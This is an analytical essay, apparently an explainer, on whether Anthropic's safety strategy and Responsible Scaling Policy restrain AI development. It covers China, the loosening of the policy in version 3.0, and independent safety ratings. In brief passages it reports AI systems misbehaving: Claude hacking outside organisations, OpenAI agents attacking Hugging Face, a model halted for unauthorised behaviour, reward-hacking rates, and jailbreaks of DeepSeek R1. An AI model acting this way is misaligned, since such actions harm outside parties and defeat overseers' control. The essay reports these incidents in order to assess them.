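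These loopholes may well explain the small gap, but they make Anthropic's theory hard to test. Anthropic can cite a growing gap as evidence that the controls work and a shrinking one as evidence that they need to be stricter. Renting chips abroad also weakens Amodei's 2025 argument that a million chips would be difficult to smuggle, because a company that rents chips in Southeast Asia doesn't have to smuggle them.

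### Safety practices at Chinese developers

The race to the top depends on pressures that are much weaker in China. A developer in Beijing probably loses fewer candidates to Anthropic than OpenAI does, so it hears less about why they preferred Anthropic. Chinese businesses cannot reward Anthropic for its caution because Anthropic refuses to sell to them. And a California law has little effect on a company that trains and sells its models in China.

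Published research can reach China more easily. Chinese developers can read about Anthropic's classifiers and copy them, although these do little for the open-weight models that many of them release. News of Anthropic's capabilities also reaches China, and it can encourage competition instead of caution. After Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a "fully automatic Gatling gun". People who see Mythos this way are more likely to want China to build an equivalent model than to want its developers to adopt scaling policies.

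Evidence about safety practices at Chinese companies is limited. METR's list of safety frameworks included none from mainland China, but it was not a complete survey of Chinese developers, and a company can take precautions without publishing a framework. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

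Tests have also found weaker safeguards in some Chinese models than in American ones. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, used a common jailbreaking technique on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models did.

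Anthropic competes with these companies and chose the figures to support its case, though it did not run the tests itself. Anthropic also says that more researchers in Chinese laboratories now worry about safety. The Chinese government is better placed than Anthropic to help turn that concern into changes in what the companies do, because it can make rules for all of them.

This is why Amodei's third step relies on governments. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in September, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, urged both countries to discuss pacing in their AI talks. Amodei later welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

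### Whether talk of a race makes restraint harder

Many critics think Amodei's warnings about China undermine his call to slow down. Trump dismissed efforts to slow AI as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) objects to the plan on similar grounds. Trump and Leavy share Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead, but they see it as a reason not to slow down.

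Anthropic did not invent this way of thinking. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American officials came to believe that human-level AI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Amodei's 2025 essay contains similar ideas. Tarun Chhabra, one of the advisers Transformer names, went from the Biden White House to Anthropic, where he leads national security policy.

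Anthropic has also been inconsistent about the word "race". In December 2025, when Anthropic was trying to repair relations with the White House, a spokesperson stressed the importance of America and its allies "winning the AI race". Five months later, the company wrote that "race" could falsely suggest there was a finish line.

Other critics think the language provokes China. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called his warnings "fearmongering" that would disrupt global cooperation. The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and claimed that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Beijing wants the chip controls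 lifted, so it would probably have objected even if Amodei had argued for them in milder language.

Falcucci's objection in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* is harder to dismiss because he accepts that the controls may be sound. He cites research suggesting that negative portrayals of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against a shared threat. He would emphasise what both countries stand to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. His objection has some support from the Oxford model, in which enmity makes a race more dangerous.

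The White House took steps towards a hotline within two weeks of the foreign ministry's complaint, so Amodei's language did not prevent modest cooperation. American models were only months ahead at the time, which suggests that small agreements don't require the large lead Anthropic wants. A deal to slow development would require far more of both governments, so the hotline is weak evidence about the conditions for one.

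The physicist Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy itself is contrary to American security. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest. Anthropic can answer that a lead gives developers time to solve the problem of control, but this answer works only if they spend that time on safety instead of on extending the lead.

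### Commercial interest and the cost of the controls

Limits on Chinese developers would also help Anthropic's business. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). These models are often much cheaper than Claude. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Amodei was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares when he proposed the rules.

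In reply, Anthropic can point to the business it has given up. Amodei wrote in November that the company had repeatedly sacrificed revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the ban on Chinese-controlled customers could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, and that no major American AI company had publicly taken such a step before. However, one of Anthropic's stated reasons for the ban was that these customers could use distillation to compete with American companies, so the ban may also have protected some of its sales.

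Anthropic's support for export controls is a better sign of conviction in one respect, because it put the company at odds with Nvidia and Microsoft, as Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported in 2025. Anthropic continued to argue for the controls after both companies became its suppliers and investors. It has been less strict about its own funding, as MGX's investment shows.

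Some critics think the controls are too strict, whatever Anthropic's motives. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the contest will have many losers and no winners. China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for products such as missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that the American AI boom relies on many data-centre components from China. Tighter controls could therefore make it harder for American companies to build the computing capacity that their lead depends on.

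## Whether the policy restrains scaling or makes it acceptable

Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In 2023 Anthropic made a narrower promise, to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. People who worried about AI disagreed from the start about whether this would restrain the company or give it a respectable reason to keep going.

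### The debate of late 2023

In the first version of the RSP, Anthropic set out what it would do if a test suggested that a model was close to needing the next AI Safety Level:

1. If the security measures for that level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training.
2. If they were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had raised the alarm too early.
3. If the alarm was premature, it would write new tests, update the policy and resume.
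4. If the model really was close, it would not resume until it had defined the next level and put the security measures in place.
5. If the model had already passed the line, it would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Supporters saw this as a conditional pause. Hubinger argued that the text made clear when Anthropic would stop, and he preferred that to a general moratorium with no conditions for ending. Holden Karnofsky, who did not yet work at Anthropic, expected far more people to agree on pausing under certain conditions than on pausing immediately. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely can still accept that a company should stop if tests show that its model could help people build weapons. Karnofsky hoped that such agreement would make good regulation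 easier to pass. Paul Christiano thought voluntary policies were not an adequate substitute for regulation but made effective regulation more likely.

The critics made several different charges, and each needs different evidence.

Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, thought the policies were poor risk management. A capability threshold describes what a model can do but doesn't state how likely or how severe a catastrophe the company will accept. A reader could learn that Anthropic would act if a model helped novices make weapons, but not whether it would tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack or only one in a million. Anthropic also ran the tests and could replace them after an alarm. Zvi Mowshowitz worried that a company would be tempted to explain alarms away, though he recognised that a company with no way to cancel a false alarm would try not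 to raise alarms.

Other critics objected that the policy reassured the public. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disliked the name "Responsible Scaling Policy". He thought it implied that a company can scale responsibly and that an AI developer should keep scaling by default. Mowshowitz would have accepted the name "Conditional Pause Commitments". He also asked whether scaling could be responsible if it led someone else to scale irresponsibly.

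The broadest criticism is that Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for everyone else to race. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, was a prominent critic of this kind in 2023. The commentator Liron Shapira later made the same argument, according to Albergotti (2025) in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincerely worried, but he accused the company of "tractability washing", or making the safety problem look manageable. He argued that when people this worried build AI, they make it seem acceptable for anybody to build it.

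On this view, even a flawless policy could do harm, but the charge is hard to test. OpenAI and Google were already building larger models before the RSP existed, and neither has publicly cited it as a reason to continue. Shapira also objects more to Anthropic's existence than to its policy, since a company with no policy could give rivals the same excuse.

### Who has to prove what

Under the RSP, Anthropic could continue scaling unless a test indicated danger. Some critics wanted to reverse that default, so that developers would not build stronger models unless they really needed to and would define in advance what counted as a need.

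Anthropic later partly accommodated its critics by requiring stronger safeguards when there was doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold, as happened with Claude Opus 4. But staff had to argue that a model was below the threshold only if they wanted to avoid those safeguards, and nobody had to show that building the model was a good idea.

The critics also feared that voluntary policies would displace regulation. In 2023, people who wanted governments to act could either campaign for direct limits, such as a cap on the computing power a company may use to train a model, or work on tests and conditional commitments in the hope that governments would adopt them later. In a discussion of version 3.0, one critic estimated that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and money had gone into the second approach. Others disputed this, pointing to technical research that had continued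 in the meantime, and a member of METR's staff said that few of its employees had left full-time technical safety jobs to join it.

Karnofsky replied that politicians had shown almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs. If he is right, the campaign that the critics preferred would have achieved little in those years. But a well-funded campaign might have created some of that interest, so it is hard to know. The laws that did pass left out the pause, which is consistent both with the critics' fear and with the possibility that legislators would never have passed anything stronger.

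### What version 3.0 changed

The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this language in Version 3.0 in February 2026.

Anthropic had always allowed itself some exception based on what competitors did, but the exception grew. The table summarises Williams and Freund's history of it.

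| Versions | Main promise | What competitors could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind | Looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | No training or release of catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Lower safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
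| 3.0 onwards | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons | Stronger safeguards only if other companies adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead |

Under the middle versions, Anthropic could use the exception only if its rival's conduct posed a serious risk and Anthropic added only a small one. It also had to acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers the subject in a separate appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in version 3.4.

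Suppose a threshold requires security that no developer has achieved. If a careless rival has already passed it, Anthropic can continue under both version 2.2 and the current policy. If Anthropic is far ahead of everyone, both versions favour waiting. The rewrite matters most when Anthropic arrives first and a rival is some months behind. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to wait unless the rival was about to pass the threshold too, but the current policy allows it to go ahead. This situation is likely to be common, because leading American developers are usually only months apart.

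Some internal checks remain. If Anthropic's decision to proceed depends partly on the argument that rivals already pose a similar risk, its board and the trust that helps choose the board must approve the Risk Report. But Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to keep its remaining unconditional promises.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The new policy likewise argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

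This is a reasonable account of a collective-action problem, but the problem was just as visible in September 2023, when Anthropic hoped rivals would adopt similar limits and had no assurance that they would. Anthropic had since seen other companies write frameworks, but it did not think they had accepted limits strict enough for it to pause alone safely.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a fuller defence. He was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises, but he is married to one of the founders and so has a financial interest in its success. He argued that unilateral commitments had been the wrong tool. In his earlier writing, he had expected if-then commitments to work mainly through government policy and suggested that companies could abandon them if a less careful developer was close to building something more capable. He also thought a completely new kind of risk management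 was bound to change a great deal as people learned from it.

He also argues that a strict promise can produce misleading tests. If crossing a threshold triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has a reason to decide that its model has not crossed it. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its automated-R&D threshold fits this argument, because by then the threshold no longer carried an implied promise to pause. Critics can accept the argument and still ask what the threshold is for, since the announcement informed the public but did not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything.

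### Broken promises

Karnofsky acknowledged that people had easily formed the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it couldn't later abandon its commitments, and he held Anthropic responsible for that impression. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly told him more than a dozen times that the company was bound in this way. He said they had contrasted the RSP with the vaguer assurances about not advancing the frontier and encouraged him to hold the company to the policy.

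In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He thinks this will make coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between developers and governments. Some people had reportedly chosen careers partly because of the pause commitment. Karnofsky thought such claims probably had some truth, but he was surprised how few specific examples anyone had given of who had promised what and who had acted on it.

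The written record supports the critics' account of the impression Anthropic created. A company that calls something a public commitment can't expect most readers to find the exception in a footnote. The record also supports Karnofsky's smaller point that the exception existed from the beginning and became broader well before 2026. So the promise was always weaker than it sounded, and Anthropic did little to correct people who took it at face value.

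Even some harsh critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise. Mowshowitz was glad the company had announced the change in advance instead of quietly breaking its rules when they became inconvenient. Habryka, whom he quotes, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but believed people should still hold the company to account. He wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, though not because the RSP required it. Another participant in the 2023 debate conceded that Habryka's side had judged the policies better.

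Williams and Freund also began with a negative view and became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic:

- keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind
- keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt the company to claim that it was adding little risk
- drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its decisions

They preferred the last of these, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But they saw a real loss, because a pause by a leading developer would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies continuing will not have the same effect. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for the goals in its Roadmap.

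### What kind of example is left

A race to the top depends on rivals seeing that a company can adopt careful practices and stay competitive. By dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic told them that a company acting alone could not keep the most demanding part of its policy and stay competitive. A rival that never wanted to promise a pause can now point out that the company best known for safety doesn't promise one either.

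One can argue for the opposite view. Suppose there are two firms, and each firm that pauses benefits both by 2 because serious accidents that would discredit the industry become less likely. A firm loses 3 by pausing, and if it pauses alone, it also loses 2 in sales to its rival.

| Outcome | Anthropic | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Only Anthropic pauses | −3 | 4 |
| Both pause | 1 | 1 |

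If Anthropic promises to pause whatever happens, the rival gets 4 by carrying on and 1 by pausing, so it carries on. If Anthropic promises to pause only when the rival does, the rival gets 0 by carrying on and 1 by pausing, so the conditional promise is the better way to get both firms to pause. Mowshowitz makes the related point that stating the condition openly gives others more reason to follow.

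This only works, though, if the offer is specific and the rival believes it. In version 3.0, Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" its industry-wide recommendations, which is weaker than promising to follow them as soon as named competitors do. In a second post under the same title, Mowshowitz calls the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argued that if Anthropic doesn't meet the standards it recommends for everyone, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed. Rivals also have more reason to doubt a new promise from Anthropic because they have seen it withdraw an earlier one.

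Williams and Freund concluded from Anthropic's reasoning that if careful companies can't act alone, they should push harder for laws. In February, both thought Anthropic's efforts fell short of this. By November, Anthropic had moved closer to their position. Amodei's proposed legislation would block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Anthropic had stopped imposing a similar rule on itself nine months earlier.

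### The exchange between Calvin and Amodei

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode asked which of Anthropic's actions showed what kind of company it was, and listed nine things that worried him. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his criticism followed the company's response to complaints about its leaked draft bill. Amodei answered Calvin two days later with nine decisions from about the past year that he said had made AI safer at a high commercial cost.

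Most of Calvin's items are ways Anthropic competes or loosens its rules, while Amodei's are sacrifices, so the two lists measure different things. The table groups the items by their connection to the RSP.

| Group | Amodei's list | Calvin's list |
|---|---|---|
| Costs that the RSP caused, at least in part | Strict biological safeguards; detailed risk reports and system cards | – |
| Costs with other causes | Support for SB 53; the Mythos delay; the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*; the dispute with the Pentagon; support for export controls; no sales to Chinese-controlled companies; 5% of its stock for a public benefit fund | – |
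| Ordinary competition | – | A team to design its own chips; computing deals worth $500 billion; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research |
| Looser rules, lobbying and public statements | – | Version 3.0 of the RSP; the separate compliance framework; a letter to Congress about hacking incidents; the remark about "second place"; the draft bill |

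Only two of Amodei's nine costs have much to do with the policy. The biological safeguards have the clearest connection, because a threshold in the RSP led Anthropic to switch on ASL-3, which the company still promises to keep. But the policy did not set exactly how many harmless questions the filters would block. The policy also requires the Risk Reports, although California and the European Union now expect similar documents.

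Anthropic delayed Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. The delay probably hurt the company's position in the industry more than any other act of restraint, and the RSP did not clearly require it. Cyberattacks were never a formal category in the old policy, which listed them only as something the company was assessing, and version 3.0 dropped them altogether. Version 3.0 took effect in the same month that Anthropic first had a Mythos model. The company's most visible act of restraint therefore came from its leaders' judgment rather than from the system of thresholds it had asked others to copy.

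This supports Amodei's case by suggesting that Anthropic will sometimes give up an advantage when no rule forces it to. It gives less support to the claim that the RSP restrains the company. A rival can copy a written threshold more easily than the judgment of Anthropic's executives.

Calvin's four competitive items predated the September essay, as Amodei pointed out, but they are still relevant to how fast Anthropic develops AI. Amodei defended both version 3.0 and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better, including the letter to Congress. In that letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test for incidents in which Claude hacked outside organisations, and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. Mowshowitz interprets Amodei's reply to mean that some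 mistakes are inevitable and that the overall record is good.

Counting the items on each side can't settle the argument, because a company could make many real sacrifices and still speed up the race more than those sacrifices slowed it. Calvin's list includes the things most likely to speed up the race, such as using Claude to develop its successors, and Amodei offered no estimate of their effect.

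### What would count as restraint

The best evidence that the policy restrains scaling would be a documented case of Anthropic delaying or cancelling a model because of the RSP. The documentation would need to specify the threshold or missing safeguard and show that Anthropic could otherwise have gone ahead. No case so far clearly meets this standard.

The ASL-3 launch comes close to being an example of restraint. Anthropic cited the policy as its reason for the safeguards, but it had them ready when it released Claude Opus 4, so they changed the product without visibly postponing it. Fable 5's overly broad biology filters also had a real drawback, but Anthropic accepted it to avoid a delay, so they are an example of adding safeguards to stay on schedule.

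The policy can work without causing a pause if the prospect of one makes teams finish their safeguards early, as Amodei said it did in 2023. But outsiders can't easily distinguish a company where this happens from one that changes its thresholds whenever they would delay a release, because both release their models on time. A single documented delay would therefore be stronger evidence that the policy restrains scaling than many statements of intent.

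According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks. He attributed the delay to wanting to hold the company to a higher standard of safety, not to any particular incident. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models.

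Reports differ on how much Anthropic had stopped. The headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) refers to the release of a single model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would be a bigger step than delaying the start of one training run.

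The six-week delay took staff away from work on making models more capable, so it was more than symbolic. Amodei called it substantial in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But WPXI attributes the delay to a general decision to raise standards, and does not mention the RSP or a threshold that the next model had failed to satisfy. Anthropic also acted amid strong public pressure, less than three weeks after it told investors that it met the automated-R&D threshold. The threshold may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone can't establish that.

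The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, which makes it harder to argue that any unilateral pause would be ruinous. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, since investors may have been reacting to something else or may have expected six weeks to make little difference to sales.

In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The model already existed, and OpenAI said the problem was unauthorised behaviour. Companies can evidently stop for reasons that have little to do with Anthropic's policy, so a delay at Anthropic is evidence for the RSP only if the policy played an identifiable part.

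In his November essay, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out. The 2023 RSP had at least named tests that would make Anthropic confront the question. Amodei has said he will extend the current delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. An extension would be stronger evidence that the policy restrains scaling if Anthropic identified the requirement it had not yet met and kept waiting even after a rival released a better model.

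## Tests of success and what independent ratings show

If Anthropic could trace a long delay to one of its thresholds, that would show that the policy restrains the company. But the race to the top is also a claim about other companies and about the danger to everyone. The table lists five tests of that claim, from easiest to hardest.

| Test | Measure | Data available | Result that would count as failure |
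|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rivals adopt similar documents | Number of frontier developers with a published safety framework | METR's lists; the signatories of the Seoul commitments | Most leading developers still have no framework years after the RSP |
| 2. The documents have comparable content | How many of the RSP's main elements they contain, and how precisely | METR's counts; outside ratings of the texts | Most frameworks have no capability thresholds, or attach no safeguards to them |
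| 3. Companies follow them when it costs something | Delays, lost sales or refused customers that a company can trace to its framework | System cards, evaluators' reports, news reports | Companies rewrite or waive the rules when they become expensive |
| 4. Anthropic's example caused this | How much later, if ever, a rival would have acted without Anthropic | Dates, citations, accounts from rivals' staff | Rivals would have done the same at about the same time |
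| 5. Total risk is lower than it would have been | Expected harm with Anthropic compared with expected harm without it | Expert opinion and rough estimates of the pace of AI | Acceleration adds more risk than the safeguards remove |

The data are worse for the more demanding tests. Anyone can count published frameworks. To find out whether a company gave anything up by following its framework, outsiders need to know what it would otherwise have released, and when. To judge whether Anthropic caused a change or made the world safer, they have to estimate how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

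### Anthropic's grading of itself

When Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, it also assessed how well the policy had worked. It counted its own safeguards as a success because the need to meet the ASL-3 standard had pushed staff to build increasingly accurate filters. It also found that ASL-3 was feasible at a reasonable cost to the company. The other successes it listed were the frameworks and filters at rival companies and the laws that require frameworks.

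It listed two failures. The capability thresholds had not created much agreement about the risks, and governments had moved slowly while AI advanced quickly. Anthropic gave three reasons why the old policy could not continue as designed:

- Its models came close to thresholds without clearly crossing them, and its own doubts made it harder to persuade others to act.
- Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.
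- One company could not meet the requirements planned for the higher levels. RAND's top security standard, SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" according to RAND itself.

Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

In its assessment, Anthropic is candid about what went wrong, but its evidence mostly concerns the easier tests. It named no rival that had lost money by following a framework, and its argument that it influenced others rests largely on the order of events. It also did not estimate how much it had accelerated AI development. Both failures it lists are benefits that did not arrive rather than harms it may have caused. A company could therefore get full marks on this kind of assessment and still have increased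 the total risk.

Williams and Freund raise a similar concern about the new policy, under which Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Ratings by outsiders avoid part of this problem.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published the longest series of ratings, with four editions of its index. Its staff gather public documents, news reports and companies' answers to a survey, and sort the evidence into indicators in six areas. A panel of outside experts then gives each company a letter grade in each area. The experts grade against absolute standards, but each decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades within each area, then averages the six areas. A score of 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

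The table compares the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) with the July 2026 edition for the six companies that appear in both.

| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | C+ | 2.66 (C+) | +0.53 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | C+ | 2.28 (C) | +0.96 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | C | 2.01 (C) | +0.46 |
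| Meta | 0.65 (F) | D | 1.32 (D+) | +0.67 |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | 1.11 (D) | D | 0.88 (D-) | −0.23 |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | D | 0.65 (F) | −0.10 |

OpenAI improved faster than Anthropic, cutting Anthropic's lead over it from 0.81 points to 0.38. Google DeepMind also improved but fell slightly further behind Anthropic. The average score of the five rivals rose from 1.08 to 1.43, but Anthropic's lead over that average grew. If a race to the top had reached the whole industry, xAI and Z.ai should have improved as well.

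The area grades show where the three leaders improved.

| Area, December 2024 to July 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ to C+ | C to C+ | C to C+ |
| Current harms | B- to B- | D+ to C | C+ to C |
| Safety frameworks | D+ to B- | D- to C+ | D- to C |
| Existential safety | D+ to D+ | D- to D+ | D to D |
| Governance and accountability | C+ to B | D+ to C | D+ to C- |
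| Information sharing | D+ to B+ | D- to B- | D to B- |

All three improved most in their frameworks and disclosure. Anthropic's grade for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, did not change. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, no company scored above a D in this area. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI had reached only a D+. One would expect this if documents spread more easily than solutions to the hardest safety problems.

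Small changes in the scores may mean little. The first edition used 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, while the latest uses 37, including new ones for safety incidents and military work. The panel has also changed. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C looks worse than it is, because its score is only 0.02 points below a C+.

The method also rewards openness. The institute cannot check most of what companies report or see how much they spend on protecting their model weights. Companies get credit for answering its survey, which xAI did in earlier years but not in 2026. A secretive company with good safeguards could therefore score below an open one with worse safeguards. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, is the president of Encode, which sponsored SB 53. The reviewers grade companies partly on how they try to shape such laws. The institute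 keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether her grades differed from the others'.

The latest edition uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic let in embedded evaluators or delayed its next model.

### Retreats from the promise to pause

In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. That judgment is debatable for Google DeepMind, whose current framework still contains conditions for halting release and development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report to suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

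This comes close to failing the test of whether companies follow their frameworks when doing so is against their interests. The companies changed the rules before a pause came due, so nobody learned whether they would have paused. On the other side, Anthropic and OpenAI both put biology safeguards in place after their models approached a threshold, which is evidence that companies do follow their frameworks.

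One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates support this only in part. OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. But Anthropic had broadened its own exception for competitors six months before OpenAI acted, though METR had suggested such a clause to everyone in 2023. If Anthropic deserves some credit for the spread of frameworks because it acted early, it also deserves some blame for the spread of exceptions.

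Reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade, a B-, because they found it the most detailed. They also found that companies rarely state their thresholds in numbers. xAI has no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses a threshold. A framework can therefore contain the same elements as the RSP without having the same effect.

### Ratings of the frameworks and the models

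METR checks which elements each framework contains. Its list also gives a rough measure of compliance with the Seoul commitments. By December 2025, at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework. The institute found in July 2026 that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai still had none. The leading American developers have adopted similar documents, but their main Chinese and European competitors have not.

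The policies of the three earliest adopters, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are also broadly similar in content, according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a comparison of the 2025 versions.

SaferAI, founded by Siméon Campos, rates the quality of AI companies' risk management. For its first ratings, in October 2024, its researchers assessed how companies searched their models for flaws, identified ways the models could cause harm, and reduced the risks. According to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, Anthropic came first among six companies. SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak", and gave xAI 0 out of 5.

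In 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. None was rated better than "weak". Google DeepMind had declined since October 2024, and OpenAI had overtaken it. Like the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI found OpenAI close behind Anthropic, but it found that Anthropic had also declined since October 2024. A gap can narrow because the leader gets worse, so a smaller gap is not by itself evidence of a race to the top.

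*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies a more detailed version of this approach. It assesses twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. This is a tougher standard than METR's, because a framework can mention a safeguard but describe it far less precisely than a nuclear operator would. The Future of Life Institute also uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its framework grades, although its own reviewers do the grading. The two organisations may therefore agree about frameworks partly because they share material.

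Other testers examine the models directly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. Among other things, the tracker measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's two best-known current models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best on prompt injection, with Anthropic's close behind.

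A race to the top would produce rivals that beat Anthropic on particular measures. But customers already want a model that does its job and resists hijacking, so OpenAI and Google might have made these improvements anyway. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, and customers have much less reason to pay for those safeguards. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a race to the top on safety.

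### How a six-month difference changes the verdict

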